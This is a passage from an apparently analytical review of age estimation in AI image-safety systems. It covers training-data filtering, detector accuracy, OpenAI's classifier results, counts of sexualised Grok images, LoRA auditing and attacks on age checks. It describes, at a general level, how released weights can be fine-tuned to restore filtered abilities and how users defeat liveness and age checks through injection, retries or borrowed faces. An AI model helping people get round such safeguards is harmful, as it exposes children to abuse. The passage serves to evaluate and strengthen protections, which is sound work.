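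To find out whether filtering makes such misuse harder, Creţu and colleagues trained image models on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. They could not legally test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, which also requires the model to combine a child with something else. Filtering made these images harder to obtain, but the researchers conclude that it gives only limited protection even when a company keeps its model closed and users can only send prompts. It gives none when the company releases the model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves, because people can then train the model further and restore what even a perfect filter removed.

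Creţu and colleagues' stand-in for CSAM may be easier or harder to generate than CSAM itself, and their models are much smaller than commercial ones. They expect filtering to be less effective in larger models, because more child images slip through and the models generalise better. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a closed service can also check prompts and finished images. A better filter might not need to find every child, since a tiny figure in the background may contribute little to what a model learns. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures matter most.

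Filtering also changed how the models drew adults and places. When asked for a mother, the filtered models drew women who looked older. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face pictures was more likely to draw women and mothers as paintings or in another artistic style, and had more trouble drawing playgrounds. CC3M includes many pictures without people, so enough empty playgrounds probably remained for its model to learn from. A more precise filter solved some of these problems but created others. For example, the CC3M model drew fewer recognisable playgrounds.

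### Why another study reports 99%

In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) used a version of LLaVA to detect 99.0% of images of children. They wanted to protect children's privacy, so they looked only for real children with visible faces. Creţu and colleagues count it as a miss when a detector overlooks a cartoon child or a girl facing away from the camera, but *Neglected Risks* does not.

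The test pictures were also easier in one respect. Caetano and colleagues searched the captions of #PraCegoVer, a set of Brazilian Instagram posts, for words connected with topics such as childhood, family and school, then selected 701 pictures with identifiable children and 663 without. Creţu and colleagues argue that this may have inflated the result, since it leaves out pictures of children whose captions give no hint of them. The 99.0% is also the highest of 72 results on the same pictures, from eight models with three settings and three questions each.

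That detector flagged 24.4% of the pictures without a child, but the test may have been unusually hard because Caetano and colleagues deliberately included misleading pictures, such as one of a woman holding two dolls. The detector flagged only 15.4% of all 272,245 pictures in their cleaned collection, which includes pictures with and without children, so its false alarm rate on everyday Instagram pictures must be lower than 24.4%.

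On 100,000 pictures from another collection, Open Images, the same detector found 71.7% of the child images and flagged 16.2% of the others. Part of the drop comes from bad labels. Caetano and colleagues found many adult women labelled "girl", and some people labelled as both child and adult. But the detector also missed real teenagers who looked like adults, and this group matters most for a threshold at 18.

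The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. With a simple question, a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral found about 87% of the child images and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. When the researchers told it to ignore drawings and children whose faces were not visible, it found about 15% of the child images and wrongly flagged 62% of the others, which is worse than guessing. It may have treated the exceptions as the question. Most other versions performed well with the same instructions, so a developer who changes the model or the question needs to repeat the test.

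### Faces that are hard to read

When a face is visible but blurred, dark or turned to the side, better training can help. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) combined several public collections of faces, with about 300,000 pictures for training. Adults heavily outnumbered children, which pushed the model's estimates towards adulthood. A plain age estimator needed a threshold of 32 instead of 18 to miss only 1% of minors. One of the best algorithms in NIST's test needed a threshold of only 26 to miss fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds in immigration portraits.

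Gaul and colleagues kept an existing face-analysis network unchanged and trained a small network with five outputs on top of it. One output estimates age, and the others indicate whether the person is under 12, 15, 18 or 21. During training, the researchers used pictures of children more often than random sampling would have. They left people aged 15 to 20 out of the training for the under-18 output, because such borderline cases can hurt training more than they help, but still used those pictures to train the age estimate.

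With the threshold set to find 99% of minors, 45% of the people the plain estimator flagged were minors, compared with 56% for the new model. On 20,000 pictures chosen for awkward poses, strong expressions or poor quality, the shares were 38% and 51%, and the new model still found about 99% of the minors. These shares depend on how many minors a test contains. The average error on the standard test fell only slightly, from 4.18 to 4.07 years.

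Few developers in NIST's test seem to have trained a separate classifier for the age limit. Gaul and colleagues did, and it helped.

Head angle had surprisingly little effect on detection, but image quality mattered. The model found 97% of minors in the blurriest fifth of the pictures and 93% in the least colourful fifth. It also found only 94% of Black and Asian minors, but many of those pictures came from lower-quality collections, so the test can't separate the effect of race from that of image quality. Every test picture contained a face, so the results don't cover children seen from behind.

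Some pictures may not contain enough information for anyone to judge a person's age. Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, ran six cameras for 17 days on a farm in Zimbabwe and found that people could not verify the software's age estimates for small faces lit from behind. Camera placement affected the results more than the choice of model. On close-up pictures of children's faces, widely used open-source tools were wrong by 18.7 to 22.9 years and systematically mistook children for adults.

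A developer cannot control where users stand when they take photographs. When a picture has no readable face, the developer can treat the person's age as unknown and apply the stricter rules, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT accounts whose owner's age is uncertain. This would also restrict many harmless pictures of adults.

### When the model recognises the person

A vision-language model can also estimate age without judging how old the person looks. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32. It estimated his age at 50, and gave the same estimate after they covered the picture in heavy noise. The model had apparently recognised Smith and given his age at about the time its training data ended. The researchers call this the identity shortcut.

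To measure its effect, they compared six vision-language models with MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator that is unlikely to have learned celebrities' faces. If f is the vision-language model's estimate and g is MiVOLO's, then

effect of the shortcut ≈ average |f − g| for recognised celebrities − average |f − g| for a random sample

The subtraction removes the ordinary disagreement between the two estimators. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was 4.48 years for celebrities it recognised and 3.03 years for the random sample, an effect of 1.45 years. The effect was 1.16 years for Gemma 3 and less than half a year for the other four models, too small to distinguish from chance. One of those four, Qwen 3.5, disagreed with MiVOLO by almost eight years in both groups, which Imgrund and colleagues take as a sign that it uses the shortcut even for people it cannot identify correctly.

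People who aren't famous can also suffer from this if the model mistakes them for someone who is. The researchers collected 200 pictures from a video platform that were too recent for the models to have seen in training. On about 18% of them, Qwen 3.5's internal activity looked like its activity when it recognises a celebrity. The figure was 11% for Gemma 4 and zero for an older Qwen model.

The most worrying case for a safeguard may be an old photograph of someone who became famous as a child. If the model recognizes the person and reports their present age, an editing service could treat a picture of a 12-year-old as a picture of an adult. Imgrund and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, or how this shortcut affects decisions about whether someone is under 18.

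Asking the models to ignore who the person was and look only at the face made no difference. The researchers therefore changed the models' internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They recorded the activity in the first half of each model's layers, at the point where it had just read the end of the question. They averaged these recordings separately for people it recognised and people it did not. For each new picture, they then pushed the activity away from the first average and towards the second:

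steered activity = original activity + 3 × (average for unknown people − average for recognised people)

The factor of 3 came from trial and error on separate pictures. Across five models and two test sets, steering cut the mean absolute error by 10.8% on average. Gemma 3 improved the most, and its error on photographs of ordinary people fell from 8.4 to 6.2 years. Gemma 4 became slightly worse on celebrities.

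Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, so Imgrund and colleagues could not try it on Gemini. Google has that access, but a smaller company that pays to use another company's model faces the same limit as the researchers.

The shortcut also makes popular benchmarks misleading, because many of them consist largely of celebrity photographs. A model that has memorised an actor's age gives the same answer when the picture is blurred or noisy, so it seems robust. Most of the vision-language models were less stable on pictures of strangers than on pictures of celebrities, while the two specialised estimators were about equally stable on both.

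Training on famous faces can also mislead developers about how well an estimator works on ordinary people. Gaul and colleagues trained an estimator on one collection of celebrity photographs. Its error was 4.2 years on other pictures from that collection, but 23.1 years on FG-NET, which follows ordinary people from childhood onwards.

Some image-safety monitors build on the same families of models. According to *KidsNanny* (2026), ShieldGemma 2 is Gemma 3 with extra training, and LlavaGuard is based on a later version of LLaVA. Neither is primarily an age estimator, and the extra training may have weakened the shortcut or left it intact. A developer who uses such a monitor to judge whether someone looks under 18 would need to test it on people it cannot have memorised.

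A large general model does not necessarily estimate the ages of such people more accurately than a specialised one. Gaul and colleagues' specialised model had an error of 3.6 years on FG-NET, while Gemma 4, the most accurate of the steered models, had an error of 5.1 years on a subset of the same collection.

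## People who do not exist: estimating age in generated images

Age estimators seem to work about as well on generated portraits as on some real photographs. A bigger problem is that image models often draw people who look older or younger than the prompt specifies. It is uncertain how much this matters for a threshold at 18, because none of the main studies compares software with human viewers on generated people close to that age.

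### Three possible right answers

A person in a generated image has no birth date, so the error in an age estimate depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a user asks for a portrait of a 25-year-old woman. Most people who see the result think she looks 16, the service's age estimator returns 21 and a second estimator returns 20. The service's estimate is four years below the age in the prompt, but "adult" is still the correct verdict. It is five years above the age viewers see, which would mean the service has missed a minor. It is within a year of the second estimator's result.

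The prompt is the easiest standard to obtain, since every generated image comes with one, but it records only what the user asked for. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), people estimated the ages of girls in images generated from prompts that stated an age. They estimated that one girl was 7.8 when the prompt had asked for a 14-year-old. When the prompt had asked for an 18-year-old, their estimates ranged from 18 to 26. These are individual examples, and the prompts also varied in the adjective describing the girl, which may have changed how old she looked. If a prompt asked for a 25-year-old woman, a safeguard that relied on it would treat her as 25, however young the model had drawn her.

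Human viewers measure apparent age directly, but they disagree. If four viewers in ten think a figure is under 18, a tester would label her an adult by majority vote but a minor under a more cautious rule, so the choice of rule changes the estimator's score. People also share some of the software's biases, such as overestimating the age of smiling faces.

Generated figures may be harder to judge if the model mixes signs of different ages. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026*. In the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, an analyst suggests that some generators may depict younger children more easily than the physical signs of early puberty, typically at ages 11 to 13.

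A second estimator can check millions of pictures, but it shows only whether the two programs agree, so it misses any mistake they share. The method works better for comparing image models. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used the age classifier FairFace on faces generated by the image model Stable Diffusion, and found that version 3.5 produced younger-looking men and women than version 2.1. Flattering adjectives in the prompt also tended to produce younger people, particularly women. A developer who upgrades an image model may therefore get more figures of borderline age from the same prompts.

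In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image models, FairFace also confused faces from prompts for ages 10 to 19 with faces from prompts for ages 20 to 39. The researchers often couldn't tell the two groups apart by eye either, and concluded that the fault lay mainly with the images. If they are right, a better estimator would not recover the prompted age, because the picture does not show it.

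### Actual age and appearance in law

Criminal law has faced the same choice of standard. US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2256) defines a minor as "any person under the age of eighteen years", which depends on actual age. For computer-generated images, it adds a test of appearance and covers a sexually explicit picture that "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor". The test depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude, and it excludes drawings and cartoons. Congress adopted this wording in 2003, after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on images that "appear to be" of a minor.

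For some offences under the main US statute on such material, defendants can still argue that everyone shown was an adult or that no real minor was involved. A separate obscenity law (18 U.S.C. § 1466A) covers many of the generated pictures that these defences would exclude, because prosecutors need not prove "that the minor depicted actually exist".

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 relies more openly on appearance. It covers pseudo-photographs, meaning images that look like photographs, and treats the figure shown as a child if that is the "predominant impression conveyed", even if "some of the physical characteristics shown are those of an adult". The EU's 2011 directive covers "any person appearing to be a child", but lets member states make an exception for someone who "was in fact 18 years of age or older".

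The two kinds of test can give different answers:

| Person shown | By actual age | By appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 17-year-old who looks 22 | Minor | Adult |
| Real 22-year-old who looks 16 | Adult | Minor |
| Generated figure who looks 16, from a prompt for a 25-year-old | No answer | Minor |

Because these laws combine the tests, the real 17-year-old keeps the protection shown in the second column. Writing "25-year-old" in the prompt doesn't change the verdict for the generated figure. Human viewers' judgment is therefore the closest of the three standards to the legal question, although a court judges one picture in context, while a tester averages over thousands.

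### Is the generator wrong, or the estimator?

When a tester scores an estimate against the prompt, the result combines two errors:

estimate − prompted age = (apparent age − prompted age) + (estimate − apparent age)

The first bracket is the generator's error and the second is the estimator's. These errors can cancel out, for instance if the generator makes someone look three years too young and the estimator overestimates by three years.

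Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025), in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, measured only the combined error. They wrote 12,960 prompts for photorealistic selfies, covering 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78, with equal numbers of men and women. Three image models generated a portrait from each prompt. MiVOLO, which is publicly available, and JAM, the researchers' own commercial estimator, then estimated the ages. The table shows the MAE between the estimated age and the age in the prompt.

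| Image model | MiVOLO | JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 2.99 years | 3.52 years |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.89 years | 3.58 years |
| Flux | 5.26 years | 4.68 years |

Switching estimators changed the average error by 0.3 to 0.6 years, while switching image models changed it by up to 2.3 years. Both estimators also did worst on Flux. This suggests that the image models cause most of the difference in error, unless something about Flux's style misleads both estimators.

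The results for teenagers support the same conclusion. For prompts specifying ages 10 to 19, JAM's error was 1.92 years on Stable Diffusion's portraits but 4.80 on Flux's. JAM's estimates still rose fairly steadily with the age in the Flux prompts (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). This is consistent with Flux getting the order of the ages right but drawing many teenagers several years too old or too young. For prompts specifying ages 20 to 29, the correlation was only 0.38, so JAM could barely distinguish a person meant to be 21 from one meant to be 28.

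Relative to the age in the prompt, JAM's estimates were also lower for women than for men with both image models. On Flux's portraits, they were 2.18 years above the prompted age for men and 0.66 years above it for women. On Stable Diffusion's, they were 0.26 years below it for men and 1.10 years below it for women. Most software in NIST's tests shows the opposite pattern with teenagers, overestimating girls' ages more often than boys', so the image models may be drawing women younger than requested.

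The estimators contribute to the largest errors. With JAM, 2–3% of the portraits from Flux or Stable Diffusion seemed more than 11 years too young and another 3–5% more than 11 years too old. MiVOLO produced considerably more such outliers on the same Flux portraits, so at least some of the extra outliers must come from MiVOLO. Novikov and colleagues did not ask people to judge the portraits' ages, which could have shown which estimator was right about each one.

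Götzinger and Frick (2026), in *When Synthetic Faces Fail*, found stronger evidence against the generator. They wanted to train age estimators on generated faces to avoid collecting photographs of real children. They began with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which specialises an image model with less computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. Each of their 199 LoRAs was meant to generate one sex at one age, and together they produced 29,850 faces.

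Estimators trained on those faces had errors of 21 to 27 years, even at ages for which the LoRAs had plenty of real photographs to learn from. For comparison, guessing 50 for everyone would give an average error of 25 years if people's ages were spread evenly from 0 to 99.

Götzinger and Frick then replaced each intended age with an estimate from an existing age estimator and trained again, which cut the error by about half. The generated faces had looked plausible but had not shown the ages on their labels, so the generator caused most of the error that relabelling removed. The existing estimator must also have been reasonably accurate on the generated faces, or its labels would not have helped so much. The remaining error could come from mistakes in the new labels or from details of ageing that the generated faces lacked.

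*Perceiving Age Beyond Reality*, a Brazilian study by Xavier, Araujo and colleagues, used human viewers as well as automated tools. It compared real photographs, 3D characters made with design software and 54 faces from the image model DALL-E 3, all meant to show people aged 20 to 30 or 60 to 70. Four phone apps estimated the age shown in every image, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, chose between "young" and "old".

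| Pictures | Average error of the apps | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real people from the FairFace collection | 4.84 years | 83.3% (all real people) |
| Generated faces | 5.98 years | 96.3% |
| Real celebrities | 7.88 years | 83.3% (all real people) |
| 3D characters, original skin tones | 9.20 years | 23.6% (all 3D characters) |
| 3D characters, ten skin tones | 9.08 years | 23.6% (all 3D characters) |

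The apps estimated ages more accurately for generated faces than for celebrity photographs, perhaps because the generated images had plain backgrounds and no blur. The errors are somewhat inflated because Xavier and colleagues measured them from the middle of each age range. Even a perfect estimator would appear to be off by 2.5 years on average if the true ages were spread evenly from 20 to 30. CLIP's score on the 3D characters is odd, since guessing between two labels should be right about half the time.

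The 112 human raters saw only the artificial faces and chose a ten-year age band for each. They placed the young generated faces in the 20 to 29 band 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the original young 3D characters. They placed those characters between 30 and 39 another 45% of the time. When both human and software estimates are above a character's intended age, the designer's settings are a likely cause. Most ratings of the young generated faces matched the prompt, so the apps' errors on those faces probably come more from the apps than from the images. The raters disagreed about the older generated faces, and only about a third of their answers fell in the intended range.

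A developer can't use these results to set a threshold at 18, because the youngest intended age was 20 and the generated faces came from only six characters, each in nine skin tones. More than 16% of the raters' answers for the young generated faces fell outside the two bands from 20 to 39. Some of those answers may have been in the band from 10 to 19, but Xavier and colleagues do not report how many.

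### What OpenAI has published

In December 2024, OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier for its first Sora video generator on 4,974 images of real-looking and fictitious people. Flagging a cartoon or sketch of a child counted as a mistake.

| Image | Number | Flagged as a child | Handled as OpenAI intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
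| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

(OpenAI printed the percentages for the two groups of adults the wrong way round. The table follows its counts.)

OpenAI reported that 81% of the flagged images showed realistic children, a measure called precision. Almost all the other flags were on fictitious children. If the classifier had been meant to flag every child, drawn or realistic, those flags would have been correct, raising precision to 97.8%. But it would have found only 71% of the children, because it missed 727 of the fictitious ones.

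The test does not show how well the classifier judged photorealistic people who don't exist. OpenAI's examples of fictitious images were animation, cartoons and sketches, and it did not say which category a lifelike generated portrait belonged to. It also gave no breakdown by age, so the realistic children may have included many toddlers and few 17-year-olds.

Three months later, OpenAI adapted the classifier for image generation in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three labels for an uploaded picture: photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, or no photorealistic person. On nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. It recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so it must have labelled nearly all the remaining adults as children. That is roughly one adult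 in five, compared with one in 38 in the Sora test.

The two sets of images may differ, and OpenAI had also tuned the new classifier to treat borderline cases as children. This had a limited effect on adults, because a child label blocked edits to the uploaded picture, but ChatGPT could still draw a photorealistic child from a text prompt under its other safety rules.

OpenAI has disclosed less since then. For Sora 2, it referred readers to the 2024 card for details of its child-safety measures and reported no new classifier results. Neither that card nor those for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 show how often the software mistakes a generated 16-year-old for an adult.

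### How many Grok images showed minors?

Researchers outside the companies have used age estimates to measure harm as well as prevent it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, when users were asking it to undress people. The report used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to estimate the apparent age of anyone shown. The model estimated that someone was 18 or younger in 2% of the images, or about 400.

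Many people repeated the figure with a slightly different meaning. It covers people who look exactly 18, who are adults, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) described the same 2% as people "appearing under 18". In The Independent's *X users generating sexual images of children as young as 13*, AI Forensics' head of research gave the figure as "at least 2 per cent". AI Forensics notes that the 2% also includes fully clothed people.

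Bouchaud gives no error rate for Gemini's age estimates. In Ren (2026), *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, a comparison of 34 models on real faces, the newer Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error, but it was still wrong by 4.3 years on average. Even rare mistakes matter when the share is this small. Let p be the true share of images showing someone who looks 18 or younger, m the share of those images that Gemini misses and f the share of all other images that it wrongly flags. Then

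observed share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p shows which true shares would produce an observed 2%:

| Images of minors missed (m) | Other images wrongly flagged (f) | True share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% |

(For brevity, "minors" here includes people who look exactly 18.)

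The classifier for the first Sora wrongly flagged 2.6% of realistic adults as minors. A tool with that error rate would flag more than 2% of Grok's images even if Grok had generated no minors.

Bouchaud also checked the flagged images by hand and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal clothing, some apparently under five. Those 30 images, 0.15% of the sample, are firmer evidence than the 2% figure. But the check could not find minors whom Gemini had misclassified as adults, because it covered only flagged images.

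The count may have missed many such images. About 13,900 of the images showed women, whose median estimated age was 22.5, so Gemini put the women in roughly 7,000 images at 22.5 or younger. If human viewers thought that 6% of the unflagged women in that group looked 18 or younger, the total would double. Many of the pictures were also edits of real photographs. If Gemini judged a real 17-year-old to be 21, the count would miss an actual minor.

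The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another non-profit, identified 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January, The New York Times (2026) reported. That is 0.5%, more than three times the share that Bouchaud confirmed by hand. The two counts used different dates and definitions, so the results do not contradict each other.

The group scaled its result up to the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the period, a total given in Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and estimated that more than 23,000 were sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could shift the estimate further, and a larger sample would not correct them.

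### Testing without making illegal images

Testing a safeguard by asking a model for CSAM is also illegal in some places outside the United States. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several jurisdictions even a failed attempt is unlawful, whatever the tester's purpose.

Age estimation by itself is easier to test. A developer could generate ordinary portraits of clothed people, prompting for each age from 14 to 25, ask a panel of viewers whether each person looks under 18, and compare their answers with the estimator's. This would separate the generator's errors from the estimator's at the ages that matter most. It would not show whether the estimator works equally well on sexual images, where poses, lighting and styling may differ.

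People who want to make CSAM can train a LoRA for an openly available image model and share the small file. Websites that host such files need to identify the dangerous ones but can't lawfully try them out. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing to address this part of the problem. WebWire publicised it in July 2026 in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

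Image models of this type start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. The auditor attaches the LoRA to the model and feeds in noise without a prompt. At each step, software records the activity in some of the model's middle layers, and it never turns the result into an image. It then averages the recordings over T steps and K samples of noise:

fingerprint of the LoRA = (1/K) Σₖ (1/T) Σₜ H(t, k)

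where H(t, k) is the recorded activity at step t for noise sample k. LoRAs trained on similar material should disturb the model in similar ways, so a simple classifier can learn to sort the fingerprints into harmless, adult sexual and CSAM.

The researchers never possessed the illegal LoRAs, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. They also chose not to search for the noise that would give the clearest signal, although this is a common refinement, because the search might lead the model towards CSAM and count as intent to produce it.

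Gaussian probing identified all 126 CSAM LoRAs in a test covering three image models. The samples for each model were small (18, 34 and 74 LoRAs), so by the rule of three, the true miss rates could be as high as about 17%, 9% and 4%, respectively.

The classifier wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of harmless LoRAs as CSAM for two of the image models and 4.2% for the third, Flux. It also flagged a few percent of the adult sexual LoRAs, though Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of those had been trained on CSAM. On a site that received 100,000 harmless LoRAs in a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms for staff to review.

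An uploader could try to disguise a LoRA by rescaling its weights. The researchers simulated this with adult sexual LoRAs and measured how often a detector ranked a random sexual LoRA above a random harmless one. Rescaling lowered that figure from 92% to 83% for a detector that read the weights directly, but raised it from 92% to 94% for Gaussian probing. The researchers have not tested other disguises, or harmful abilities that emerge only when someone combines several LoRAs.

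Gaussian probing detects what a LoRA was trained on, not how old anyone looks, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular generated woman looks 16 or 20, or to measure how often an ordinary image model draws adults who look like children. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes an audit that needs even less computation, because it extracts the main direction of change in each layer of the LoRA without running the image model.

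## What happens when people try to deceive the estimator

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on people who did not try to fool the software. A user who wants adult settings can show the camera another face, replace the image before it reaches the estimator, or bypass the check. In recent US government tests, the best checks that a live person is present stopped almost all physical attacks, but most products did worse. There is much less evidence on replaced images.

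### Why accuracy does not show resistance

Hanaoka and colleagues' age tests don't cover repeated tries, disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to fool the camera. One of their measures gives more weight to the ages at which minors are more likely to attempt an age check, but it doesn't account for the methods they use to pass.

Better accuracy may not help at all against deception. If a 15-year-old gets the system to accept a picture of a 40-year-old, a perfect estimator returns 40. That estimate is correct for the face in the picture, but the service still fails to detect a minor.

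Let d be the share of minors who attempt deception, a the share of those attempts that succeed and m the estimator's ordinary miss rate. Before any second check,

missed minors = (1 − d) × m + d × a

Suppose the estimator's own miss rate, m, is 1.9%, as it is for 17-year-olds with Idemia's algorithm and a challenge age of 25. If one minor in ten attempts deception and a fifth of them succeed, the service misses 3.7% of minors. Halving m would only reduce this to 2.9%.

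The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors online treat accuracy and robustness as separate requirements. As Lueks and colleagues summarise them, a method that users can easily bypass counts as ineffective, and the assessment must consider what minors of the relevant age can do.

### Face, file and surrounding system

In a presentation attack, as defined in the ISO/IEC 30107 standards, a user puts something false in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the user bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video directly to the software. People can also exploit the surrounding system without deceiving the estimator, for example by having an adult take the check for them.

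Live-person checks mainly address presentation attacks. CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology, lists the three kinds of check in ISO/IEC 30107-1. The first is passive and analyses the picture or video without requiring the user to do anything. The second provokes an involuntary response, for instance by changing the colour of the light. The third requires a voluntary response, such as blinking at a particular moment. Testers often call a check "active" if the user has to do something, although the standard does not define that term.

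Any check for deception can miss an attack or wrongly reject a genuine user. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a rate for each error, and developers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise.

### How well live-person checks work

NIST evaluated these checks separately from age estimation. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. They named only the attack types that several developers could detect well. The table shows the lowest share of attacks missed by any algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine images.

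| Type of attack | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 62% |

The leading algorithm often changed from row to row, so a developer can't buy one product that achieves all of these results. A change in how attackers presented the same photographs also raised every algorithm's error rates. However, combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single one against every type of impersonation attack.

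Impersonation means passing as a particular person, and concealment means avoiding recognition. A minor who wants to look older doesn't need to do either, because looking like any adult is enough. The better results for impersonation may therefore not apply to age checks. Only 27 of the 82 algorithms attempted to detect concealment, and this weaker competition may explain part of the gap between the columns.

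Stricter settings catch more attacks but also reject more genuine images. One algorithm could limit its misses to 1% for type 4 concealment, but it would then reject 19% of genuine images. Grother (2025) reports in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* that NIST planned to restart the evaluation with new datasets in the second half of 2025.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive systems in a newer test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, Paravision's, met the department's threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three active systems met the threshold. One missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, and Idemia's missed 3.3% of attacks,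 rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average.

Poor light can make wrongful rejections much more common. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers and three models of phone, but did not measure missed attacks. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. Four did so when an app took the selfie automatically, and only one did in low light. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light on an iPhone 14. On a Samsung Galaxy S22, it rejected 4% in low light.

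Howard and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a typical system which rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light will reject 5.4% in low light. This adds to the number of adults who need a second check. If b is the share whom the live-person check rejects and f the share whom the estimator puts below the challenge age, then, assuming the two errors are independent,

adults sent to a second check = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − f)

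With Idemia's f of 14%, the total is 15.2% in office light and 18.6% in low light. These totals exclude any effect of the light on the age estimate. A service could loosen the live-person check so that fewer adults fail it, but it would then miss more attacks.

### Injected images and video

A live-person check that looks for signs of paper or a screen may miss an injected image because it bypasses the camera. Ngan and colleagues did not evaluate injection, but they describe it as a particular concern on personal devices, where a service can't be sure that a picture came from the real camera.

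Australia's official trial of age assurance, run by a British company called the Age Check Certification Scheme, looked at defences against both kinds of attack. The company's report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), describes capture software tightly bound to the device's camera, digital signatures that reveal tampering, and checks on the timing of video frames. Some providers had also begun training their software to recognise faces digitally altered to look older or younger.

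The trial concluded that providers showed "some resilience" to injection and that fooling a system with an altered face was "hard (but not entirely impossible)". However, its chapter on these threats lists each provider's defences without giving the share of attacks that succeeded. The basic version of one product had no such defences, so its customers had to add their own.

Independent testing matters here because it doesn't always confirm providers' claims. The trial found that its tests generally supported claims about performance, with some exceptions. The company IDmission reported an average error of less than a year for its age estimator, but the error was above 4.5 years in laboratory and school tests.

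According to the trial, software that runs entirely on the user's device removes the risk of injection, since no picture travels over the network. This protection is weaker than it seems because the user controls the device and the service must trust an answer from software it cannot fully supervise. Lueks and colleagues prefer on-device checks for privacy, and a developer who agrees has to weigh that benefit against the loss of control.

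Standards for injection attacks are less mature than those for presentation attacks. ISO/IEC 25456, which will cover the detection of injected biometric data, was still in development at the time of the trial. Project DefAI, a British-Swiss collaboration, is developing repeatable tests of deepfakes and injected video, including some designed for age checks.

### Retries, borrowed faces and repeat checks

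Online attackers can work in private and try again cheaply, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, Paravision's miss rate of 1.7% would give an attack an 8% chance of going undetected at least once in five attempts and a 16% chance in ten. These figures are closer to an upper limit, because software that has detected an attack once will probably detect it again. Retrying can also help a user who shows their own face, since age estimates vary from one picture to the next. A service can limit the number of attempts or require a document after the first failure.

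Repeated checks make deception harder, because the user has to pass all of them. Someone with a 20% chance of deceiving each check would get through three independent checks 0.8% of the time. But repeated checks also reject more genuine users. If each check wrongly rejected 5.4% of them, 15% would fail at least one of the three.

A live-person check can't catch a user who has an older friend pose for the selfie, because the friend is a live adult. The service would have to confirm later that the same person was using the account. Lueks and colleagues describe a German rule that requires providers of hardcore pornography and extremely violent content to identify users reliably and authenticate them securely at every visit. A service could do this by comparing faces, but it would have to keep data about the user's face and so lose one of the main privacy advantages of age estimation.

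Predicting age from an account's behaviour may help a service notice when someone has used another person's face to pass a selfie check. A service that stops making these predictions once a user passes the check spares adults further analysis, but loses this chance to detect the deception.

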